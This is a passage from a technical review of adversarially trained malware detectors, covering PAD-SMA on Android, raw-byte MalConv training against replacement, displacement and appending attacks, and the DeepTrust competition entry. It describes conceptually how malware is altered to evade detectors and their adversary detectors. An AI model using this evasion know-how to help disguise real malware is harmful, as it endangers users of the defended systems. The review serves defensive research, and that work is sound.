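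SMA, the attack used in training, was not the strongest gradient attack on the finished detector. On Malscan, PAD-SMA caught 97.48% of the malware under SMA but only 84.87% under PGD-ℓ1, one of SMA's three components. PGD-ℓ1 ran for 500 steps and SMA for 100, which may explain part of the difference. The result is still a problem for the argument that PAD-SMA should withstand every attack weaker than SMA, because that argument doesn't cover the attacks that did the most damage. Detection was lower under iMaxMA than under SMA by 5.7 points on Drebin and 14.0 on Malscan. Under mimicry ×30, it was lower by 20.2 and 43.8 points.

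### What made the difference

PAD-SMA differs from AT-MaxMA in several ways. It trains against SMA instead of MaxMA, and it has an adversary detector that is trained together with the malware detector. On Drebin, its attacked samples also had ten times the weight in the malware detector's loss. The weights were equal on Malscan, where PAD-SMA's lead under iMaxMA was even larger, so the weight cannot fully explain the lead.

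The comparison with ICNN shows that adversarial training is essential. Under the adaptive iMaxMA attack on Drebin, ICNN, which pairs a convex detector with an undefended network, caught no malware, while PAD-SMA caught 88.73%. However, PAD-SMA hardened both its convex detector and its malware detector, and the hardened malware detector alone might account for much of the difference.

The adversary detector helps against attackers who ignore it, because otherwise the attack on the malware detector alone would have worked better. Oblivious MaxMA got no additional Malscan malware past PAD-SMA, while adaptive MaxMA got about 14% through. Part of that difference could also come from the extra values of $\lambda$, which give the adaptive attacker more attempts per app. The SMA results are harder to interpret because the adaptive version did slightly worse than the oblivious one in both collections.

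Li and colleagues don't report results for three detectors that would have separated the causes. A single network trained against SMA would show what SMA adds without an adversary detector. PAD trained with MaxMA would show whether the adversary detector helps with the older mixture. An AT-MaxMA network with a separately trained convex adversary detector would isolate the effect of training the two together. The paper also omits results for PAD-SMA's malware detector with the adversary detector switched off. The comparison thus supports PAD-SMA as a whole against gradient attacks, but it doesn't show that SMA is better than older mixtures.

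### Attacks built for pairs of models

An attack on two models has two aims, and the sum $F-\lambda\psi$ may balance them badly. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls the result perturbation waste. For instance, the search may push the adversary score far below the threshold while the malware detector still recognizes the malware. The right $\lambda$ can also change during the search, so trying several fixed values doesn't always help.

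Their first remedy is to work on one model at a time. As long as the classifier is right, the attack follows only the classifier's gradient, and once the classifier errs, it follows only the adversary detector's. But a step against one model may undo progress against the other. The orthogonal version therefore removes the part of the step that affects the other model. To raise the loss $F$ without changing the score $\psi$, it moves in the direction

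$$d=\nabla F-\frac{\nabla F\cdot\nabla\psi}{\|\nabla\psi\|_2^2}\,\nabla\psi .$$

Suppose there are two features, with $\nabla F=(3,1)$ and $\nabla\psi=(1,1)$. Following $\nabla F$ would raise the adversary score as well as the loss. The formula subtracts $2\cdot(1,1)$ and gives $d=(1,-1)$. A small step in this direction still raises the loss, but the two features' effects on the score cancel out.

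Bryniarski and colleagues used their two attacks against four published defences for images, including DLA, which also appears in the PAD experiments. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, a common limit, and the adversary detectors used thresholds that rejected 5% of normal images. The attacks reduced the accuracy of all four classifiers to 0% without setting off the detectors.

Li and colleagues adapted the orthogonal attack to malware in five versions, three based on PGD, one on MaxMA and one on iMaxMA. Orthogonal iMaxMA reduced the share of malware that KDE, DLA, DNN⁺ and ICNN detected to between 0% and 0.5% on both Drebin and Malscan. None of the five versions affected PAD-SMA, which detected 97.64% of the malware on Drebin and 99.65% on Malscan, the same as without an attack.

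### Robust, or hard to search?

A result this good is suspicious because evasive vectors did exist. Under plain adaptive PGD-ℓ1, about 87 more Drebin apps and 458 more Malscan apps evaded PAD-SMA than with no attack. The orthogonal attacks searched the same boxes and found none of these vectors. Their failure therefore reflects how they searched and is very little evidence that PAD-SMA is robust.

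One possible cause is gradient masking, the lack of useful gradients for an attack to follow. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for images, all from one conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Some used operations without a derivative, some added randomness, and some had such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

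One of these defences replaced every colour value with a row of zeros and ones, which resembles the features used in malware detection. With adversarial training, the network kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack. An attacker who knew less about the network, and prepared the images on a different one, lowered this to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then approximated the encoding's missing derivative and reduced accuracy to 30%, because the network had learned to withstand only the weak attack used in its training. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved roughly 50%.

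Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, one of which is that a black-box attack beats white-box attacks. This suggests that the white-box search is poor. PAD-SMA shows this sign, since mimicry ×30, which uses no gradients, was the most effective attack on it in both collections. For each of the other seven detectors, at least one gradient attack did better than mimicry. On Malscan, for example, AT-MaxMA detected 47.07% of the malware under iMaxMA and 52.48% under mimicry.

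This sign does not prove gradient masking, because mimicry draws on 30 real benign apps that PGD does not have, and so could beat PGD even where the gradients are good. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of all five signs would not rule out masking either, because the signs don't cover every case. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high accuracy under white-box attacks and only fair accuracy under black-box attacks indicate some masking and some real robustness, and PAD-SMA's results fit this pattern.

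Li and colleagues explain the orthogonal results differently. These attacks use the same rule as SMA to select moves, and PAD-SMA makes $F-\lambda\psi$ concave. Concavity would make gradients a reliable guide, which is the opposite of masking. This could explain why repeating MaxMA achieves so little, but not why plain PGD-ℓ1 found hundreds of evasive vectors that the orthogonal attacks missed. The measured curvature also only weakly supports concavity, especially on Malscan.

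The orthogonal attack may also be poorly suited to PAD-SMA. It helps when changes that fool one model tend to alert the other, but PAD-SMA's adversary detector has learned to separate malware from benign apps, much as the malware detector does. Suppose $\nabla F=(3,1)$ and $\nabla\psi=(-3,-0.9)$. Raising either feature would then fool the malware detector and lower the adversary score, so an ordinary step would do both. The orthogonal direction is about (−0.03, 0.09), which discards nearly all of that useful step. Li and colleagues do not report the angle between the two gradients, so this remains a guess. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their attack without regard to how a defence works.

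A comparison of objective values could help distinguish between these explanations. On Malscan, mimicry ×30 got 46% of the malware past PAD-SMA and iMaxMA got 17%, so at least 900 apps evaded detection with mimicry but not with iMaxMA. For each of these apps, one could compute $F-\lambda\psi$ at the mimicry vector and at the vector where a gradient search ends, using $\lambda=1$ for both. If the mimicry vector has the higher value and the gradient search cannot reach that value even with many more steps, the surface is not concave in practice or the gradients are misleading. If the mimicry vector has the lower value, the search may have worked but maximized the wrong quantity, since a vector can evade both models without having the highest $F-\lambda\psi$.

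The 2023 tests also left out several attacks that could have exposed masking. Two of these, salt-and-pepper and pointwise, do not use gradients. Li and Li introduced them to malware detection in 2020 for cases where gradients are unreliable. The pointwise attack starts from a successful attack and undoes every unnecessary change. The tests omitted the transfer attacks and GDKDE too, the latter of which combines gradients with imitation.

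Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting an input as safe only if all of them fail. Li and colleagues report each attack separately. Under the stricter count, PAD-SMA's accuracy is at most its accuracy against the mimicry attack, which is 74.27% on Drebin and 53.68% on Malscan. It is lower if any other attack succeeded on an app that withstood mimicry.

### Training against mimicry

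Li and colleagues tried two ways of making PAD-SMA more robust to mimicry, both on Drebin. In the first, they raised the weight of attacked samples in the malware detector's loss from 0.1 to 1. Accuracy under mimicry ×30 rose from 74.27% to 85.27%, but F1 without an attack fell from 90.43% to 78.06%. If the share of missed malware stayed about the same, this F1 corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 7%, three times as high as before.

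In the second experiment, the researchers continued training for ten more passes through the data with mimicry ×30 as the attack. This raised accuracy under mimicry to 83.64%. Performance on unattacked apps also fell, although the paper gives no figure. Since training and testing used the same attack, the result doesn't show whether the detector would withstand other ways of imitating benign apps. They did not repeat either experiment on Malscan, where mimicry had done more damage.

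### Rebuilt apps and commercial scanners

Li and colleagues tested attacks on real software by applying mimicry ×30, iMaxMA and SMA to the apps themselves. They could alter about 1,098 of the 1,100 malicious Drebin apps and 2,790 of the 3,100 from Malscan. Most of the failures were packed apps that their tools could not take apart.

The researchers then drew 100 apps from each collection and ran them in an emulator. A program called Monkey sent random inputs to each app, and an altered app counted as functional if it went through the same activities as the original. The researchers rechecked the failures by hand.

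| Apps out of 100 | Unaltered | Mimicry ×30 | iMaxMA | SMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin: installable | 89 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Drebin: functional | 80 | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Malscan: installable | 86 | 84 | 86 | 83 |
| Malscan: functional | 76 | 58 | 65 | 64 |

In the worst cases, 65 of 89 installable Drebin apps (73%) and 58 of 84 installable Malscan apps (69%) still worked. Only 80 of the Drebin apps and 76 of the Malscan apps had worked before they were altered, so 81% and 76% of the working apps survived, much better than the three out of eight in the 2020 study. Some of the added code failed Android's own checks, and some apps stopped working because they detected changes to their system calls. Going through the same activities does not prove that an app's harmful function survived, since random inputs may never trigger it.

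Li and colleagues also compared PAD-SMA with commercial scanners on these altered apps. PAD-SMA did worse than Avira and ESET-NOD32, about as well as Microsoft's scanner, and better than McAfee, Symantec and Comodo. The test was harder for PAD-SMA because the attacker knew which features it uses but not what the scanners check for.

Other circumstances favoured PAD-SMA. The researchers did not measure the scanners' false alarms, and a commercial product that flagged 8.58% of benign apps would be unusable. Some of the attacked apps no longer worked, and a scanner may reasonably pass those. Kaspersky detected more of the altered Malscan apps than of the originals, so it may have reacted to the rebuilding itself.

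## Adversarial training of Windows detectors that read raw bytes

Li and colleagues trained PAD-SMA on altered vectors and rebuilt real apps only for testing. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained Windows detectors on altered program files. They first hardened detectors against one file-level attack at a time, then one detector against three attacks together.

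### Bytes instead of a feature list

A raw-byte detector reads the file itself, whereas a feature-based detector reads a list of features that its developers chose, such as the system calls in a program. MalConv, the network in most of the tests, takes in up to 2 MB of bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255. These values are codes, so 65 is no closer in meaning to 66 than to 200. The network therefore maps each byte value to eight numbers, called an embedding, which it learns during training.

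Reading raw bytes saves the work of designing features, but it makes adversarial training harder. There is no fixed range within which each byte can be changed independently, because changing one byte can break the whole program, and whether it does depends on the other bytes. The gradient still gives the direction to move each embedding to raise the loss, but bytes chosen this way would rarely form a working program.

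An attack on files therefore starts from changes that should keep the program working and uses the gradient to choose among them. Lucas and colleagues used three such attacks:

- *Replacement* (IPR in the paper) exchanges instructions for equivalent ones.
- *Displacement* (Disp) moves pieces of code within the file and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect.
- *Appending* (Kreuk, after the lead author of an earlier paper) adds bytes that never run to the end of the file.

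Displacement and appending make the file larger, and the researchers limited the increase to 1%, 3% or 5%.

### Why one training example could take over an hour

In earlier work, the replacement attack took an average of 4,424 seconds (about 74 minutes) per file because it has to disassemble the program, go through its functions one by one and test possible changes. One pass through the training data required 55,000 batches with four altered programs each, which would have taken about 31 years of computing at that speed. For comparison, the inner search of Al-Dujaili and colleagues consisted of 50 gradient steps on a vector.

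To shorten training, Lucas and colleagues stopped the replacement and displacement attacks after 1 to 10 rounds through the program instead of 200. Better code reduced the time for five rounds of replacement from 2,116 to 132 seconds, and for five rounds of displacement from 233 to 63 seconds. Appending took only 1 to 5 seconds. More than 140 worker processes on 13 servers produced examples in parallel, which cut the time for one pass through the data from several months to between one and ten days.

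They also found that the older code sometimes changed the same bytes twice, which could break a program. They fixed this, but the study still only assumes that the altered programs work.

### The data and the test

The dataset contained 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared in 2020. A program counted as malicious if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it and as benign if none did. As in the 2018 study, these labeling rules leave out the doubtful cases.

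The attacks work only on unpacked programs that the researchers' tools can disassemble. The training set had 101,164 such programs, 31% of them benign. Unlike the training for PAD and AT-MA, this training therefore used altered benign programs as well as altered malware, which may have helped limit false alarms.

For testing, the researchers attacked 100 malicious programs five times each, with up to 200 rounds per attempt. An attack succeeded if the program's score fell below the threshold at which the network flags 0.1% of benign test programs. They set this threshold separately for every network, so no network could appear robust by flagging more benign programs. The Android comparisons lacked this safeguard. With only 100 programs, differences of several percentage points may be due to chance.

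### Training on one attack

The follow-up paper *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the most robust network from each kind of training. The table gives evasion rates in percent, averaged over the three size limits for displacement and appending. "Highest" is the rate of the most successful single attack. The detection rate is the share of unaltered malware caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

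| Trained on | Replacement | Displacement | Appending | Highest | Detection rate (%) | Processor time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 26 | 90 | 83 | 99 | 96 | – |
| Replacement | 7 | 74 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 341 |
| Displacement | 13 | 8 | 54 | 71 | 93 | 117 |
| Appending | 19 | 65 | 35 | 80 | 87 | 6 |
| All three | 13 | 14 | 21 | 33 | 91 | 173 |

Each network withstood the attack it was trained on much better than the undefended network did, but large weaknesses remained. The network trained on replacement missed 7% of the malware under that attack, 74% under displacement and 86% under appending. Training it also took the most computing time, so an attack that takes more computation is not necessarily a good one to train on.

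Displacement training transferred better. It halved the success rate of replacement and reduced that of appending from 83% to 54%, although training included neither attack. The gap towards appending was still 46 points. Lucas and colleagues point out that displacement and appending both insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the network, so a network that learns to discount such blocks gains some protection against both.

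The training attacks did not have to be as thorough as the test attacks:

| Rounds of displacement in training | Seconds per example | Displacement attacks that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 90 |
| 1 | 28 | 30 |
| 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 63 | 13 |
| 10 | 101 | 9 |

Training with even one attack round gave most of the protection against attacks of up to 200 rounds. On Android, by contrast, AT-MA lost much of its robustness when attacks ran for longer than in training. The difference is probably that displacement usually succeeds in its first round if it succeeds at all. More training rounds did improve transfer to the appending attack, whose success rate fell from 79% to 55% as the number of rounds rose from 1 to 10.

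The training examples had to come from a search for changes that mislead the detector. The attack still succeeded 78% of the time against a detector trained on random displacement, compared with 13% against one trained on displacement that followed the gradient. Training on random replacement gave no protection. *Phantomware* (2026), a framework for detecting new malware campaigns, trains on programs with random header changes and random padding, as well as programs altered by attacks that search for effective changes. If the 2023 results carry over, the random changes will add little protection against an attacker who searches.

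Training with larger changes could even weaken the detector. Training with appended blocks of up to 5% of the file size lowered the detection rate from 96% to 17%, and appending attacks succeeded 94% of the time. The network could no longer separate malware from benign programs well, so keeping false alarms at 0.1% required a threshold so strict that little malware exceeded it, altered or not. Lucas and colleagues therefore used only blocks of up to 1% when they combined attacks.

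The replacement and displacement training was repeated on AvastNet, a network that reads only 512 KB. Every attack succeeded more often on this network, but the pattern of transfer was similar.

### Training on all three attacks

The combined network trained on equal shares of programs altered by replacement, displacement and appending. Each altered program went through only one attack. This is closer to the "average" strategy from image research than to MaxMA.

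Training one network on all the attacks removed most of the weaknesses left by training on a single attack. The most successful single attack got 33% of the malware past the combined network, compared with at least 71% for every network trained on one attack. The combined network resisted replacement and displacement somewhat less well than the networks trained on those attacks alone, but it resisted appending better than the network trained only on appending. The researchers attribute this last result to displacement training, which also helps against appending, and to the small number of examples a network needs to learn to resist appending.

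The combined network's weaker results under the other two attacks could come from interference between the attacks or from less training on each one. It was trained on the same total number of examples as each specialist, so it had only a third as many of each kind. A longer training run would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

Lucas and colleagues did not train on any pair of attacks. It is therefore unclear whether replacement contributed anything to the combined training, because the network trained only on displacement withstood replacement just as well as the network trained on the combined attacks. Replacement was also by far the slowest attack. Leaving it out would have roughly halved the average time per example, which was 66 seconds.

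The combined network was more robust than the original but missed more unaltered malware, because the fixed threshold kept false alarms constant. It caught 91.2% of unaltered malware, compared with 96.1% for the original, or about 680 more misses among the 13,906 malicious programs in the test set. Its detection rate was 83.8% after 10,000 batches and 89.1% after 25,000, so it was still rising when training ended.

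The researchers also tried an attack that the network had not seen, which changes a file's structure in several ways, such as by renaming its sections. The combined network caught 49% of the altered malware, while the original network caught 23%. Training on three attacks thus gave some protection against a fourth.

The 33% figure probably understates the danger too, because it is the success rate of the best single attack, and an attacker can try all three on each program. The tests also did not apply two of the three attacks to the same file. Lucas and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks trained on different attacks might do better than one combined network, but they did not build such an ensemble.

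### Training without working programs

Most of the computation goes into keeping the altered programs functional. In 2023, the team also tried a shortcut called Greedy, which finds the bytes that most influence the network's output and overwrites them with misleading values, without checking whether the program still runs. PAD makes a similar trade-off by training in the feature space. Training with Greedy made all three attacks less successful, but the network's detection rate fell to 86%.

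The 2024 paper improved the method and renamed it GreedyBlock. GreedyBlock groups the overwritten bytes into one to five blocks, which look more like the results of displacement and appending. It alters one program per batch instead of half the batch. Training also uses dropout, which zeroes a random part of the network's inputs and internal values so that the network cannot depend on a few bytes.

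| | Replacement | Displacement | Appending | Highest | Detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three attacks | 13 | 14 | 21 | 33 | 91 |
| Best GreedyBlock network | 10 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 96 |

The best GreedyBlock network matched or beat the combined network under every attack without training on any of them, and it detected as much unaltered malware as the undefended network. This suggests that a network needs examples that share the important traits of the attacks more than the attacks themselves. The comparison is not quite fair, however. Lucas and colleagues added dropout only to the new method, and it might also have improved the combined network. They also chose the best of 375 trained networks using the same 100 programs on which they report its results, which favours a network that was partly lucky.

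Training the winning network took nearly 11 days on one machine, not the hours stated in the title, although the fastest GreedyBlock networks needed less than 28 hours. The combined network took 173 days of processor time, or little more than one day when divided among 140 workers. GreedyBlock therefore saves hardware more than waiting time, which makes such training possible for organisations without a server cluster.

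Testing was still slow. With up to 200 rounds, a replacement attack took an average of 908 seconds per file and a displacement attack 487, and attacking all 375 networks took several months. To reduce this time, the team fitted a simple regression that predicts a network's robustness from quick measurements, such as the size of its gradients and the success of the fast appending attack. In two experiments, the predictions correlated with the measured robustness at 0.92 and 0.91. The team could almost always find the best network by attacking 50 to 110 networks instead of 375, counting both those needed to fit the regression and the most promising ones.

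The predictions worked much better for discarding poor networks than for ranking good ones. Among the last 12 candidates in a third experiment, the correlation was only 0.06. The method also uses a network's results under appending to indicate how it will do under the other attacks, which would fail for a network trained specifically on appending. Such a network let through 35% of the malware under appending but 65% under displacement.

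### Newer studies of file-level attacks

The 2023 network trained against three attacks still seems to be the most direct test of a mixture on Windows files. In 2026, Li and colleagues studied a detector that adapts to new malware every month. They hardened it in five ways, three with PGD and two with MalGuise, but never with both, so the study does not show whether a mixture would close the gap between the two.

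In another experiment from the same study, the detector learns from many older programs and a few new ones. Altering only the new malware files with MalGuise for training gave most of the protection against that attack and hardly changed detection of unaltered malware. Altering the older malware as well reduced the attack's success only a little further, but it required about 77 times as much computation and lowered malware detection by 32% to 44%.

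Li and colleagues prepared all these altered programs in advance by attacking the undefended detector. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) also provides ready-made examples, in a collection of malware altered by several attack programs that other developers could reuse. Such examples save time, but they do not adjust to the network as it learns. In the 2023 study, the workers always attacked the latest version of the network, so the examples kept targeting its remaining weaknesses.

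Raw-byte networks may also be a poor starting point. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and tested them with increasingly large changes to files and with programs collected five years later. Detectors with hand-designed features did better on almost all measures. Many deep networks were as accurate at first, but most lost that accuracy over time or failed when attackers made very small changes to files. The hardened MalConv networks were tested only on programs from the same year as their training data, so it is unknown how long their robustness would last.

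## DeepTrust: differently trained networks consulted in sequence

A 2025 competition for Android detectors tested them on apps newer than the training data and capped false alarms at 1% of benign apps. The winner, DeepTrust, contains two networks trained in different ways. It consults them in a fixed order, and one of them supplies the final answer, rather than an average of their scores.

### The 2025 competition

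Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, from the University of Cagliari and the Italian computing consortium CINI, organised the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition as part of ELSA, a European Union project on safe AI. They presented the awards in April 2025 at SaTML, an IEEE conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Three independent tracks tested detectors against attacks on feature vectors, against attacks on app files, and on newer, unaltered apps.

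The training set had 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. The test set for the first two tracks had 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. According to *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), an app counted as malicious if more than ten VirusTotal scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. A detector could enter the robustness tests only if it flagged at most 50 of the 5,000 benign apps.

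In the first track, the attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features per app, and the detection rate at 100 changes decided the winner. The attack was a genetic algorithm that started with candidate sets of changes drawn from the features of benign apps. It repeatedly recombined and randomly varied the sets that lowered the detector's score most, until the app evaded detection or the rounds ran out. It needed the detector's score but no gradient. The second track used a similar search on app files, also with at most 100 changes, and first discarded any change that prevented the app from being rebuilt.

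Entrants ran the organisers' code on their own detectors and submitted the results, according to *ELSA Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, the announcement by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Entrants could therefore study the attack while building their defences, unlike the teams in the 2019 and 2020 Windows contests. DeepTrust's developers used the attack on validation apps to choose their training settings.

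### How an app passes through the sequence

DeepTrust's two networks share the same architecture. For the first, SAdvNet, adversarial training changes up to 100 features and uses each batch of apps ten times in a row. Each time, one gradient adjusts the network and another selects the features to change next. The second, wAdvNet, gets weaker adversarial training, with up to 75 changes and two uses per batch.

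SAdvNet's training also uses label smoothing, which replaces each label of 0 or 1 with the average of that label and a random forest's score. If the forest gives a malicious app a 70% probability of being malicious, SAdvNet trains towards 0.85 instead of 1.

The finished system works as follows:

1. If SAdvNet's score is at least 0.78, this is the final score.
2. Otherwise, wAdvNet scores the app. A score of at least 0.5 is final. If the score is lower, an isolation forest (a model that separates unusual data from typical data) examines wAdvNet's internal representation of the app. If the forest returns at least 0.5, wAdvNet's low score is final.
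3. In all other cases, SAdvNet's score from the first step is final.

DeepTrust labels the app malicious if the final score is at least 0.5. The developers do not state whether a high forest value means that an app is typical or unusual, but the rule makes sense only if it means typical. In that case, wAdvNet can clear an app that resembles ordinary benign apps. The following example assumes that high means typical and uses invented values for one malicious app.

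| Version | SAdvNet | wAdvNet | Forest | Final score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.93 | – | – | 0.93 | malicious |
| 10 changes | 0.70 | 0.64 | – | 0.64 | malicious |
| 18 changes | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.62 | malicious |
| 25 changes | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | benign |

After 10 changes, SAdvNet's confidence drops, but wAdvNet still detects the malware. After 18 changes, wAdvNet's score is only 0.40, but the forest flags the app as unusual, so SAdvNet's score of 0.62 is final. If the forest had returned 0.60 instead, wAdvNet's score would have been final and the malware would have gone undetected, although SAdvNet alone would have caught it. The second step therefore loses some detections but reduces false alarms.

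The third step uses the same score as the first, with a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.78, so it doesn't add a third independent assessment. This weakens the developers' argument that the step forces the attacker to adapt once more.

As with ensembles, the argument for using networks in sequence depends on their having different internal representations. Changes that lower the first network's score may then leave the second's high, and the attacker has to evade both within the same budget.

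### A single network, an average and a sequence

To test this idea, the developers paired a plain network, trained without any defence, with each of four others, two trained with label smoothing and two with adversarial training. The averages use the mean of the two networks' scores. The sequences use a threshold of 0.75 in the first step and have no isolation forest. In the table, "adversarial-75" means training with up to 75 changes, and "smoothed-0.2" means the forest's score makes up 20% of each label. All figures are percentages.

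| Defence | Benign flagged | Caught, no attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.38 | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Smoothed-0.2 alone | 0.46 | 77.4 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| – average | 0.38 | 77.1 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| – sequence | 0.56 | 78.5 | 23.4 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| Smoothed-0.4 alone | 0.78 | 79.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| – average | 0.38 | 78.1 | 14.7 | 9.5 | 5.0 |
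| – sequence | 0.88 | 80.1 | 22.2 | 14.6 | 7.2 |
| Adversarial-75 alone | 1.06 | 81.4 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| – average | 0.52 | 79.6 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 5.8 |
| – sequence | 1.66 | 85.0 | 40.1 | 19.5 | 10.6 |
| Adversarial-100 alone | 1.56 | 84.2 | 37.7 | 17.6 | 9.6 |
| – average | 0.42 | 77.5 | 21.7 | 13.8 | 6.7 |
| – sequence | 1.20 | 82.2 | 37.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 |

With up to 25 changes, the adversarial-75 network caught 31.4% of the malware on its own and 40.1% as part of a sequence, a difference of 109 apps out of 1,250. With 100 changes, the difference was only 7 apps. The averages did worse under attack than the stronger network alone in all four cases.

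The developers suspended the 1% limit for this experiment, and the defences raised very different numbers of false alarms. The best sequence flagged 83 benign apps, the adversarial-75 network flagged 53, and their average flagged 26. The adversarial-100 network flagged 78 and caught 37.7% of the malware at 25 changes. The best sequence therefore beat a network with a similar false-positive rate by only 2.4 points.

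Much of the difference between averages and sequences comes from the final decision rule. In this experiment, a sequence labels an app malicious if either network scores it at least 0.5, so one component can flag an app that an average would pass, as in PEberus. A fairer test would lower each average's threshold until it flagged as many benign apps as the corresponding sequence.

By the same rule, a sequence should catch at least as much unattacked malware as either of its networks and flag at least as many benign apps. But the adversarial-100 sequence caught 82.2% of the malware, while one of its networks caught 84.2% alone. The sequence also flagged fewer benign apps than that network. This cannot happen if the developers used the same trained networks in both rows of the table.

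The rows for the two adversarial sequences may be swapped. Exchanging their values would make all four sequences fit the rule and remove the one exception to the developers' claim that every sequence was more robust than the corresponding single network. The 40.1% would then belong to the adversarial-100 sequence, and its gain over the single network at 25 changes would be 2.4 points instead of 8.7.

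### Does low correlation make a sequence robust?

The developers conclude that a sequence works best if its networks are dissimilar. Two-dimensional maps of the networks' last hidden layers support the claim that they differ, since the adversarially trained networks look less like the plain one than the smoothed networks do. The developers measured similarity by correlating each network's logits with the plain network's on validation apps, but two networks can agree in their outputs and still represent apps very differently.

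The adversarial-75 network had the lowest correlation with the plain network, 0.82, and in the published table its sequence was the most robust at 25 and 100 changes. But the two networks with the lowest correlations were also the only adversarially trained ones, and both were already much more robust on their own. The gain from adding the plain network, which the table gives in percentage points at 25 changes, is therefore more informative than the robustness of the whole sequence.

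| Network | Correlation with plain network | Gain as published | Gain if the rows are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed-0.2 | 0.97 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Smoothed-0.4 | 0.93 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial-100 | 0.87 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Adversarial-75 | 0.82 | 8.7 | 5.8 |

In either version, the gain does not rise steadily as the correlation falls, and four networks are too few to establish a trend. Correlation did not reliably predict performance in the 2020 ensembles either, where the more strongly correlated ensemble did better under one of the strongest mixtures of attacks.

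To show that dissimilarity causes robustness, an experiment would have to vary how dissimilar the networks are while keeping their individual robustness and false-alarm rates the same. It could, for example, compare pairs trained with and without a penalty for similar representations. The DeepTrust paper lists the lack of direct control over diversity as a limitation and suggests adding such a penalty to the training loss.

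### How DeepTrust and the other entrants did

Drebin and SecSVM were the organisers' baselines. Both are linear classifiers, but SecSVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features. The other entries used two existing methods designed for problems other than evasion. SVM-CB limits the weights of features that are unstable over time, and C-PCT updates a network in stages while keeping the answers that earlier versions got right. In the table, the last column comes from the second track and the others from the first. The developers evaluated DeepTrust on the second track without officially entering the competition there, and tested DeepTrust's two networks separately for comparison.

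| Detector | Benign flagged (%) | Caught, no attack (%) | 25 changes (%) | 50 changes (%) | 100 changes (%) | 100 changes, app files (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| Drebin | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
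| SAdvNet alone | 1.70 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 | – |
| wAdvNet alone | 0.44 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | – |

DeepTrust flagged 49 benign apps, one fewer than the limit. At 100 changes, it caught 249 of the 1,250 malicious apps, and SecSVM caught 68. *DeepTrust* correctly reports this as a 266% improvement, but four fifths of the malware still went undetected. Its win is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because no other entry used adversarial training.

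The comparison with SAdvNet is better evidence that consulting the networks in sequence helps. SAdvNet alone did better than DeepTrust at 25 changes but clearly worse at 50 and 100, even though it flagged 85 benign apps, more than the 1% limit allows. Extra false alarms therefore cannot explain DeepTrust's lead at 50 and 100 changes. It would still help to know how SAdvNet does with a threshold strict enough to meet the limit.

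When the attack altered app files, DeepTrust caught only eight fewer malicious apps than without an attack. It detected 2.17 times as much malware as C-PCT, which is 117% more, not the 217% given in the paper's introduction. The file attack could make only changes that left the app buildable, which may partly explain why it was so much weaker than the attack on vectors. In the third track, DeepTrust came second with an average F1 of about 78%, just behind Drebin at 79%, so its defences hardly affected how well it classified newer apps.

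### An attacker who knows the sequence

No attack in these tests used knowledge of how the sequence works. The genetic algorithm used only the final score, and the developers expect the switching between networks to mislead such a search. For example, if a change lowers SAdvNet's score from 0.79 to 0.77 and the sequence switches to wAdvNet, which scores the app 0.90, the final score rises from 0.79 to 0.90. The search may therefore discard a change that brought the malware closer to evading SAdvNet. Part of DeepTrust's robustness could come from this uninformative score, much as gradient masking makes a network look robust to gradient attacks.

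DeepTrust labels an app benign if both networks score it below 0.5, whatever the isolation forest returns. An attacker with access to both networks could therefore target their scores directly instead of relying on the final score. Such an attacker is realistic because the developers have published their code and thresholds. A proper test would search for changes that lower the higher of the two scores, using gradients as well as random variation. New attacks can sharply lower a detector's measured robustness, as Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's did for PAD-SMA. The quality of the search would matter less for a detector like the one in *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), which is designed so that adding features can never lower its malware score.

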